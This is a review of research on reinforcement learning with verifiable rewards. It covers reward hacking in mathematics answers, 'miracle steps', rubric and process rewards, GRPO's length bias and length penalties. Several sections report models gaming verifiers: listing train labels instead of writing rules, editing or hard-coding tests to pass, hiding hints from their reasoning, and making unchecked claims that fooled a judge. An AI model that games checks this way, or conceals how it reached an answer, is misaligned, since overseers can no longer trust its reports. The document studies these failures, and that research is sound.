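The kind of answer also seems to matter. The judge flagged 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics problems but only 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark whose answers are mostly formulas. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that integers are easier to find by search. If so, using integer answers, as AIME and DAPO-Math-17K do, makes problems easier to solve by shortcut as well as easier to verify.

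### Whether search is a fault

The main mathematics example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as hacking because the search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test.

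Finding the six primes by search seems like a perfectly good solution to me. Every whole number has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product must be the answer, and no further derivation is needed. The thallium example is different because the search did not settle the question, since another salt might also have fitted the figure. Ren and colleagues allow exhaustive enumeration when it is the intended method, but they also require the solution to use the skill that the problem targets. That requirement is sensible for a test of the skill, but it is harder to justify as a complaint about a model whose prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer.

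Even a conclusive search can be poor practice for other problems. A policy that learns to find integers by testing candidates gains little that helps it prove theorems, which have no short answer to test. People who read the reasoning to learn why something is true also learn little from a list of failed candidates.

Ren and colleagues also told three models that shortcuts wouldn't count and that they could decline to answer. On 1,008 solutions to hard problems, the strictest prompt cut the hacking rate from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. Accuracy without flagged answers also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models mostly didn't replace their shortcuts with derivations. But on competition mathematics, a milder prompt raised accuracy without flagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had apparently taken some shortcuts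 there out of habit, on problems they could have solved properly.

### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with an outcome reward. Four annotators examined correct answers that the model had reached through unsound reasoning and sorted the flaws into six types. The most common type, with 34 cases, was fairly mild. In these cases the model skipped a condition, such as by dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero.

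In the 21 cases of *miracle steps*, the reasoning makes no progress, and then the correct expression appears without any derivation. One problem was to find every pair of functions that satisfies a complicated equation. The model tried two pairs and found that each led to a contradiction. It then wrote that it would "try a different approach" and gave the correct pair. It checked the case $n=1$ and stated that the problem was solved.

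To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. For comparison, 64 different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. The researchers think the model memorized many of the answers during pretraining, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. An outcome reward would reinforce this recall, because a rollout with a failed derivation can still earn full reward if it ends with a remembered answer.

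### Why MATH-500 looks clean

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 for every model tested. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the models' solutions with the reference solutions. Their explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

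They contrast this with a task in which a model writes a critique of two responses and picks the better one. Even when the choice was correct, the critique was often flawed, 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't resemble a human's, so some of these critiques may have been valid but about different points. Still, the gap between the tasks is what we would expect if having few options makes lucky guesses common.

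Difficulty probably accounts for much of the difference. The number of possible answers can't explain all of it, because HLE and competition problems also have large answer spaces. Strong models can derive most MATH-500 answers, so they have little need for shortcuts. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues' judge flagged only 0.5% of solutions to easy mathematics problems, a set that draws on the two lowest levels of MATH-500. Mang and colleagues, by contrast, used a small model and included competition problems that it solved less than 20% of the time.

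The studies also define valid reasoning differently. A flawless numerical search has no invalid steps, so it could pass Wang and colleagues' comparison and still count as hacking under Ren and colleagues' definition. When Ren and colleagues ran a checker for mistakes in individual steps, it passed 15% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53% of the clean ones for local errors. A low rate of invalid steps on MATH-500 is therefore compatible with a high rate of shortcuts on HLE.

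### Rewarding the reasoning

One remedy is a *process reward*, which depends on the steps of the reasoning as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Mang and colleagues use a version based on rubrics. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric listing what a sound response must establish, for example that no other solutions exist. A 4-billion-parameter reward model then reads the question, the rubric and the response, and scores the response from 0 to 10. This score replaces the answer check as the reward.

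They trained the same base model with each reward, for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. Compared with the outcome reward, the rubric reward cut miracle steps in the test responses from 175 to 50 and skipped conditions from 232 to 113. Unproven assumptions fell less, from 213 to 167. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to the longer derivations. The rubric-trained model also scored higher on all four mathematics tests, whether or not the scoring required valid reasoning.

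This is good evidence that the reward affects how a model reaches its answers, but it is less clear that the rubrics caused the improvement. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the reward model and judged the final responses. A manual check found no sign that it favored the rubric-trained model, but there was no comparison run in which Gemini scored responses without a rubric. A score from 0 to 10 also provides a training signal in groups where every answer is wrong, which could raise accuracy by itself. In addition, 17.6% of the responses that the reward model scored 10 were unsound.

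A simpler process reward had mixed results. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, whose reference solutions list each calculation. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched those calculations, with a penalty for using far too many steps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% |
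| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

Process rewards greatly improved accuracy, but valid reasoning was least common with the process reward alone, even though the abstract states that process rewards improved both. The process reward credited each correct calculation separately, and the model's solutions became long and often contradicted themselves. The mixed reward looks much better, although the validity figures come from only 45 questions. Matching steps to a reference solution also penalizes any valid method that uses different intermediate numbers.

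Wang and colleagues give their model a process reward for its critique only if it also picks the right response. This beat an outcome reward alone for both of the models they trained. The process reward measures how closely the model's critique matches a human's. They found that counting only how many of the human's points the critique covered, a score the model can raise by listing more complaints, tended to cause reward hacking.

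A judge that grades reasoning can also be fooled. The judge built by Ren and colleagues accepts 83% of clean solutions and 39% of hacked ones. Used as a reward, it would have a Youden's index of 0.44, which is high enough to push training in the right direction if its errors were random, but they don't seem to be. An early version tended to miss shortcuts that read like careful analysis. In one case, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but a human expert found that the number was $23^2 \times 1867$. Training against such a judge could teach a policy to write more convincing claims of this kind.

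### Lists of labels instead of rules

Sometimes the answer itself shows which method produced it, and then a better verifier can help. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". As in the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, the usual verifier checks only the labels, so a response can pass by listing them ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on).

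Since the question asks for a rule, accepting the list is an ordinary false positive. Helff and colleagues detect this error by renaming the trains and rechecking the same response. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list that mentions train 0 fails. No similar test exists for an answer like 24, because the number is the same however the policy found it.

Each model was given 1,000 puzzles, and the count covered responses that passed the first check but failed the second. GPT-5-nano produced 368 of these, GPT-5 produced 4, and GPT-5-mini produced 83 at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest. Some responses disguised the list as a rule, such as by defining an eastbound train as one that has car 0_1 or one of several other named cars.

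The abstract presents such shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models trained without RLVR listed labels, but neither did two models trained with it, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3.1, which had the same training as the 32-billion-parameter version plus a longer RLVR stage, listed labels 13 times. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so their classification is an assumption.

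A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming check. In the run with the usual verifier, the training reward and the reward under the renaming check rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the other leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the run trained with the renaming check. This was a single pair of runs, but the verifier clearly caused the gap because nothing else differed between them.

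### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

Process rewards and judges of reasoning both rely on the assumption that the text shows how the model found its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested that assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose prompts hinted at a wrong option, and rewarded it for choosing that option. They ran six versions of this setup, each with a different kind of hint.

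The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six versions, it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its responses. It often argued that the wrong option was correct. A judge reading only the reasoning would have seen a bad argument but usually no sign of the hint.

Trainers don't normally reward wrong options on purpose, as this experiment did, but a wrong reference answer has a similar effect. The reward never penalized the model for mentioning the hint, yet the model still left it out of its reasoning. If a remembered answer can influence a response in the same way, grading with a rubric may catch the obvious miracle steps but miss those presented with a plausible derivation.

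### Whether the habits spread

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of reward hacking in RLVR. In one, training is robust to a verifier's false positives, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. An experiment with a number puzzle supports parts of both.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine several numbers to reach a target, and gave them a program that tests the solution. The models could edit both the solution and the test, so they could solve the puzzle or change the test to accept anything. When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the other models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2%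 of these had passed by cheating.

That was enough to change the outcome for several models. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept Qwen's rate near zero. Trainers often filter worked math solutions by final answer alone, which would let unsound reasoning through in the same way.

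The cheating also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. The share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 3% after imitation to 17% after reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B. The models copied expected outputs from the visible tests into their programs, which was a different trick from the one they had learned on the puzzles. Another language model identified the cheating, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators.

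It is unclear whether anything similar happens with mathematical shortcuts. Khalifa and colleagues write that answer matching in mathematics leaves no loophole to exploit, which seems to contradict Ren and colleagues. Both can be right, because they have different goals in mind. A model that finds the correct answer by searching has succeeded if the goal is a correct answer, but its reward is undeserved if the goal is a derivation. Even then, testing candidate integers is very different from rewriting a test, and none of these studies shows that one leads to the other.

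A broader worry is that models learn to pursue the reward itself. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can stumble on a trick that earns reward without having any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave exactly as intended because it expects the grader to catch any cheating. A policy that searches for integers could easily be reward hacking without being reward-seeking.

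Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking. They take copies of a model from different stages of RLVR and train each on invented documents that describe what its grader prefers and what another authority, such as the user, prefers. They then measure whether later copies follow the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find this shift toward the grader.

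This is mildly reassuring about one openly documented model, though its RLVR stage may have been too short to produce the effect. The Olmo 3 models didn't list labels in the train puzzles either, but Olmo 3.1 began to after further training. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, this extra training, about three weeks of RLVR, also roughly doubled how often the model remarked that it was being tested.

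## How training changes the length of reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although its reward didn't depend on length. One main explanation is that longer reasoning solves more problems, so rewarding correct answers indirectly favors it. The other is that GRPO's loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, favors long responses whether or not they help. Both can happen in the same run, but only the first justifies generating the extra tokens.

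### When longer responses are right more often

Suppose some rollouts stop at their first result and others check it, which takes more tokens. If the checked answers are right more often, GRPO makes checking more common, and the average response gets longer. If checking usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the same reward would make responses shorter.

R1-Zero rechecks its work more often than the model it started from, but it isn't clear how much this helps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models on 500 questions from MATH. The starting model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait", and R1-Zero's extra reflection didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. This comparison can't show whether rechecking helps, because a model probably rechecks most on questions it finds hard, where its accuracy is lower anyway.

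### How GRPO's loss favors long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues traced the other explanation to one factor in the formula. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Leaving out clipping and the drift penalty, the update from a group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$ and each gradient is the direction that makes one token more probable. Each token therefore has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, where the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the weights are:

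| Response | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

In standard policy-gradient theory, every token in a response is weighted by the response's advantage $A_i$, whatever its length. GRPO divides this weight by the response's length in tokens, giving $A_i/|o_i|$. It therefore penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers and rewards each token more in shorter correct ones. For example, it penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token wrong answer with the same advantage.

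These two pressures oppose each other, so it is less obvious why the average response should get longer. If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, the pressures cancel. Suppose half of the correct and half of the wrong responses in the group above have 100 tokens. The combined weight of these short responses is 0.0173 − 3 × 0.0058, which is zero apart from rounding, and the weights of the long ones also add up to zero. The formula therefore explains the growth in the length of wrong answers better than the growth in average length.

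*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong answers to grade-school problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average between step 100 and a late stage of GRPO training, while correct ones stayed at 212. This 5% growth comes from a small number of wrong answers, because the test used only 100 questions and the models get most such questions right.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions lengthen responses because more of the rollouts are wrong. The number of wrong rollouts alone can't explain the added length, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero however many rollouts are wrong. Hard questions may simply need longer solutions.

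The pressures toward short and long responses no longer balance if training uses only correct or only wrong responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO favors short responses when it trains on correct samples alone and long ones when it trains on wrong samples alone. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler method that also divides by response length produced longer outputs when trained on both kinds than when trained only on correct responses.

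### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It removes the division by length and by the standard deviation, so every token in a rollout has the weight $r_i-\mu$. With this change, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer during training and accuracy held up, so the extra tokens had apparently brought little benefit.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 questions, after 27 hours on eight A100 processors. That score reflects the whole recipe, including the base model and prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of Dr. GRPO's correction to the loss. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* offers a more direct comparison, although it mainly studies how training on correct samples differs from training on wrong ones. The accuracy trends stayed the same when the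 researchers switched to the corrected loss.

PPO training can have the same bias as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all the popular open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect the practice came from pretraining, where every training text fills a context of the same length, so the division introduces no bias. A PPO run with growing responses therefore doesn't prove that growth happens without the bias.

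DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

The loss on every token in a group is now divided by the same number, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized as much as each token in a short one. When the DAPO team added its techniques one at a time, this change raised the AIME 2024 score from 41% to 42%.

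How much the choice of loss matters depends on the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that with GRPO's loss, Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote much longer wrong answers than correct ones, and training was unstable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitation, trained stably with the same loss. They point to the spread of lengths among responses to the same question, which had a standard deviation of 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the distilled one. If all responses to a question had the same length, GRPO's loss and DAPO's would be identical.

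Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) pushes length the other way. GRPO compares each token's new and old probabilities, while GSPO compares those of the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

GSPO still gives long responses less weight per token, but it clips on $s_i$, so a response drops out of the update entirely once its $s_i$ moves too far. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used limits that let $s_i$ rise by 0.25% for a correct response but fall by only 0.2% for a wrong one. They argue that this excludes more wrong responses than correct ones, so the correct ones dominate the update. Among correct responses, the length bias favors short ones. In runs that differed only in the loss function, an image-and-text model wrote longer responses with GRPO than with GSPO.

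Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division:

| Model | Loss | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the same division therefore limited how much longer wrong answers grew under GRPO, but made responses at least 50% longer under GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the longer responses as a sign of greater capability. The accuracy gains are large, especially for the bigger model, but LUSPO also changes how much each response counts in the update, so the table doesn't show that the extra tokens produced the gains.

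### Responses that reach the token limit

Every training run has a maximum response length. A response that reaches it stops mid-reasoning, usually without a boxed answer, and the simplest approach is to give it a reward of 0. This discourages rambling but also penalizes sound reasoning that was a few hundred tokens from the answer, which affects the update in the same way as a false negative.

A soft penalty starts before the limit, so the policy gets a warning. DAPO's version adds the following to the reward of a response with $\ell$ tokens:

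$$\begin{cases}0 & \ell\le \ell_T-\ell_C\\[2pt] \dfrac{\ell_T-\ell_C-\ell}{\ell_C} & \ell_T-\ell_C<\ell\le \ell_T\\[2pt] -1 & \ell>\ell_T\end{cases}$$

With a limit $\ell_T$ of 10,240 tokens and a buffer $\ell_C$ of 2,048, the penalty starts at 8,192 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 9,216. The LUSPO runs used a milder version that never falls below −0.3.

A soft length penalty, like a format reward, can create a training signal in a group where every answer is wrong. If seven wrong responses are short and the eighth has 9,216 tokens, the long one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Halving the penalty wouldn't change these advantages.

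The third treatment, masking, excludes responses that reach the limit from the loss, so training neither rewards nor penalizes them. In DAPO's step-by-step comparison, masking raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%, and the soft penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%.

Masking could also remove useful pressure against endless responses. Nohara and colleagues saw something similar with GFPO, a method that samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest. GFPO is meant to shorten responses, but both models they tested wrote longer ones with it than with no length control. The researchers suspect that dropping the long responses meant the policy was never penalized for long failures. They didn't test masking, but it also drops the longest failures.

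Their other tests suggest that many of these responses were not close to an answer. When they doubled the test-time limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, about the same share of responses still reached the limit.

A length limit can also be too tight. R1-Zero's responses became much longer and more accurate after its limit was raised late in training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method that gives no credit to correct answers beyond about 4,000 tokens lowered the AIME 2024 score from 41.0% to 32.5%. On the easier MATH-500, the same limit lowered the score by less than a point and reduced token use by three quarters.

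### Rewarding and penalizing length directly

A trainer who wants longer reasoning could reward it. Yeo and colleagues tried this in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), with a reward that penalized long wrong answers less than short ones, as GRPO's loss does by accident. Their model learned to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, so they added a penalty for repeated phrases.

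Penalties for length are now more common. The developers of Kimi k1.5 compare each response with the shortest and longest in its group. The reward for a correct response changes by a weighted multiple of

$$0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

If the responses in a group range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the length term adds 0.5 to the reward for a correct response of 2,000 tokens, adds nothing at 6,000 and subtracts 0.5 at 10,000. A wrong response gets the same penalty if it is longer than 6,000 tokens but no bonus if it is shorter.

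RLOO-LP penalizes only correct responses:

$$R=c\left(1-\alpha\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ell-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the lengths of the correct responses to the same question. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.9, and one two standard deviations longer gets about 0.82. Wrong responses always get 0, so a long correct response still gets a higher reward than a short wrong one.

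The adaptive length penalty (ALP) is strictest on questions that the policy already answers well:

$$R=c-\beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(\text{acc},\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where acc is the policy's accuracy on the question. With $\beta=0.00001$ and groups of eight, an 8,000-token response loses 0.07 on a question that seven of the eight rollouts solve, and 0.01 on one that a single rollout solves. The idea is to save tokens on easy questions and leave room for reasoning on hard ones.

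Li and colleagues object to adding any length term that doesn't depend on correctness, because the policy can then raise its reward by getting shorter without solving anything. In their own tests, adding such a term lowered task performance at every strength they tried, and training with Kimi k1.5's penalty collapsed. Their method, GR³, multiplies instead:

$$R=c\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

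with $\bar\ell$ the average length in the group. They compared several approaches after 800 steps (the penalty in the fourth and fifth rows is the one in RLOO-LP):

| Length control | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| No credit beyond 4k tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| No credit beyond 8k tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
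| Penalty on correct answers, α = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Penalty on correct answers, α = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

GR³ cut token use by a third on AIME and by more than half on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy. Penalizing the length of correct answers did not hurt accuracy on AIME but lowered it seriously on MATH-500, even with a weight of 0.01. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias toward shallow reasoning on easier problems. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the weight cancels in groups where every answer is correct, so a small weight can still have a large effect.

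Their case against additive penalties is too general, though. ALP subtracts its penalty from the reward for right and wrong answers alike, and Nohara and colleagues used it to train a series of working policies. One run failed, at $\beta=0.0001$, but the same configuration worked when they started it again.

### Accuracy peaks at a middle length

Nohara and colleagues studied how accuracy varies with length when little else about the training changes. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math-17K. They sampled 16 rollouts per question, each up to about 16,000 tokens long, with no drift penalty and no soft penalty near the limit. They compared GRPO's loss, DAPO's loss, RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO, which gives short correct responses more weight, on the distilled model, and only DAPO's loss and ALP on the other two. They trained with each length penalty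 at several strengths to get policies with different average lengths for each model.

The pattern was clearest in the distilled model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 rose with length up to a middle length, then fell for the longest policies. The three penalties gave similar curves. After a separate training run on code, the model's accuracy on two programming tests also peaked at a middle length.

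The most striking result came from Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2024, its best ALP policy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

The evidence from the two Qwen3 models is mixed. Among the ALP policies for Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy peaked at intermediate lengths on three of the four tests, but the policy with no penalty matched or slightly beat that peak, so a penalty saved tokens for this model without improving its accuracy. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length across the whole range for both models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

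The researchers suggest that AIME 2025 is the hardest of the four tests, so even the policies with the longest responses hadn't reached the point where accuracy starts to fall. This explanation is plausible, but Qwen3-4B-Base's best scores on the two AIME exams differ by only about 3 points, which is a small difference to explain opposite trends. Each exam has 30 questions, and each policy comes from one training run, so some of the contrast could be due to chance.

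At least for the distilled model, neither the longest policies running out of room nor the shortest ones training on fewer tokens explains the falling accuracy. The pattern remained when the researchers doubled the response limit at test time. The shortest policies also still did worse when every policy had the same computing time, which gave the short ones more training steps.

Nohara and colleagues investigated the loss of accuracy by sampling answers to each question repeatedly, 64 times on most tests, and identifying the most common one. *Mode accuracy* is the share of questions for which the most common answer is correct. *Mode leakage* is the average share of samples that differ from the most common answer. On most tests, mode accuracy kept rising as reasoning got longer, even after ordinary accuracy had leveled off or begun to fall.

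An invented example with two questions shows how this can happen:

| Policy | Correct on question 1 | Correct on question 2 | Most common wrong answer to question 2 | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 90% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer | 60% | 45% | 20% | 52.5% | 2 of 2 |

The longer policy now favors the right answer to question 2, but it gives the right answer to question 1 less reliably. Mode leakage rises from 35% to 47.5%. In three of the four cases the paper presents in most detail, leakage was also high for the shortest policies, which didn't consistently give any one answer. It was lowest near the lengths with the best accuracy.

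This account describes the loss of accuracy more than it explains it. If the most common answer is right more often while single samples are right less often, then on some questions the samples must be spreading from the correct answer to various wrong ones. The paper doesn't examine the reasoning to find out why, but a longer chain of thought may contain more chances to abandon a right answer.

A middle length of reasoning is best for people who take one answer per question. A policy that reasons longer may do better when they take a majority vote over many samples, but this uses much more compute.

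Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, also got their highest accuracy with an intermediate length penalty, though the difference could easily be noise. They trained a model to answer questions about audio and varied the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.2. Accuracy on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 78.0% with a weight of 0.15 and between 77.2% and 77.7% with the other weights.

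### When responses get shorter

Responses got shorter in Med-RLVR and in Guo and colleagues' runs with weak distractors, both of which used multiple-choice questions. With integer answers, a model that drops its reasoning should usually earn less reward.

The LUSPO experiments offer some support for this. When Liu and colleagues used GSPO to train an image-and-text model on ViRL39K, a collection of questions about charts, diagrams and science, response length collapsed. When they added the integer-answer questions from DAPO-Math-17K, each with a blank image attached, responses grew longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this growth to the more complex reasoning that the added questions need. Those questions are harder and also less guessable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of answer type. The loss function also mattered, since LUSPO kept responses long on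 ViRL39K alone.

The GSPO model averaged 43.6% on six tests both after its response length collapsed and when the added mathematics prevented the collapse, so the short responses were apparently long enough for those tests. These scores don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that the collapse severely restricts the model's capacity for complex reasoning.

Training on questions with integer answers can still produce short reasoning. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base with GRPO five times, each time on a different sample of 2,048 DAPO questions. Two runs ended with average responses of 652 and 831 tokens, far below the limit of 10,240. They also had the lowest average scores on six mathematics tests, 24.7% and 26.8%, while the other three runs scored between 29.8% and 34.7%.

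The paper's own method, MCPO, gives more of the credit for a correct answer to tokens where the model's top two choices were close. It raised the average score by 6.6 points and made responses two to three times as long. Across all ten runs, the correlation between length and score was 0.87. The experiments don't establish whether the better scores came from the longer reasoning or from the change in credit, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The longest of these runs averaged only about 4,100 tokens, so the result is compatible with a peak at 6,600 tokens.

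Length can also fall for reasons unrelated to the questions. In a preliminary run on DAPO-Math-17K, Nohara and colleagues sampled responses to 512 questions at a time and made 16 successive updates from them. Responses became shorter and scores fell. When they kept the same reward and training set but sampled responses to 64 questions at a time and made a single update before sampling again, length rose steadily and scores stayed stable. With 16 updates, a gap grew between the probabilities computed by the software that generates responses and those computed by the software that trains the model. The researchers think this mismatch contributed to the instability.

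## Whether a higher test score comes from the reward

A model's score on a mathematics test can rise even when its reward has nothing to do with mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR questions. In one experiment, they replaced the verifier with a random reward, which gave each rollout a 50% chance of receiving 1, whatever it contained. After 300 steps, the score on MATH-500 had risen from 49.4% to 70.8%, compared with 78.5% for training with true rewards.

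Other rewards that ignored or contradicted the answer key also worked:

| Reward | A rollout earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer matched the reference | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matched the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answers | it matched the untrained model's most common answer, on questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 points |
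| Random | the coin came up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format only | it contained a box with something in it | 13.8 points |

The gains mostly didn't carry over to other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, but the Llama and OLMo models nearly always stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random, wrong or based on format. OLMo-2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer and one that trains on a single question. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, didn't improve the others.

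Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the random-reward result.

### Amplifying a habit

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it also made up the output. This worked surprisingly well. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

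When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, the share of its responses containing code rose to 95.6%. Averaged across rewards, 58% of the model's gain came from questions on which it switched from ordinary language to code. Forcing each response to begin by announcing a Python solution raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same reward ruined the base models that Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal sums, because the output those models made up for their code was nearly always wrong.

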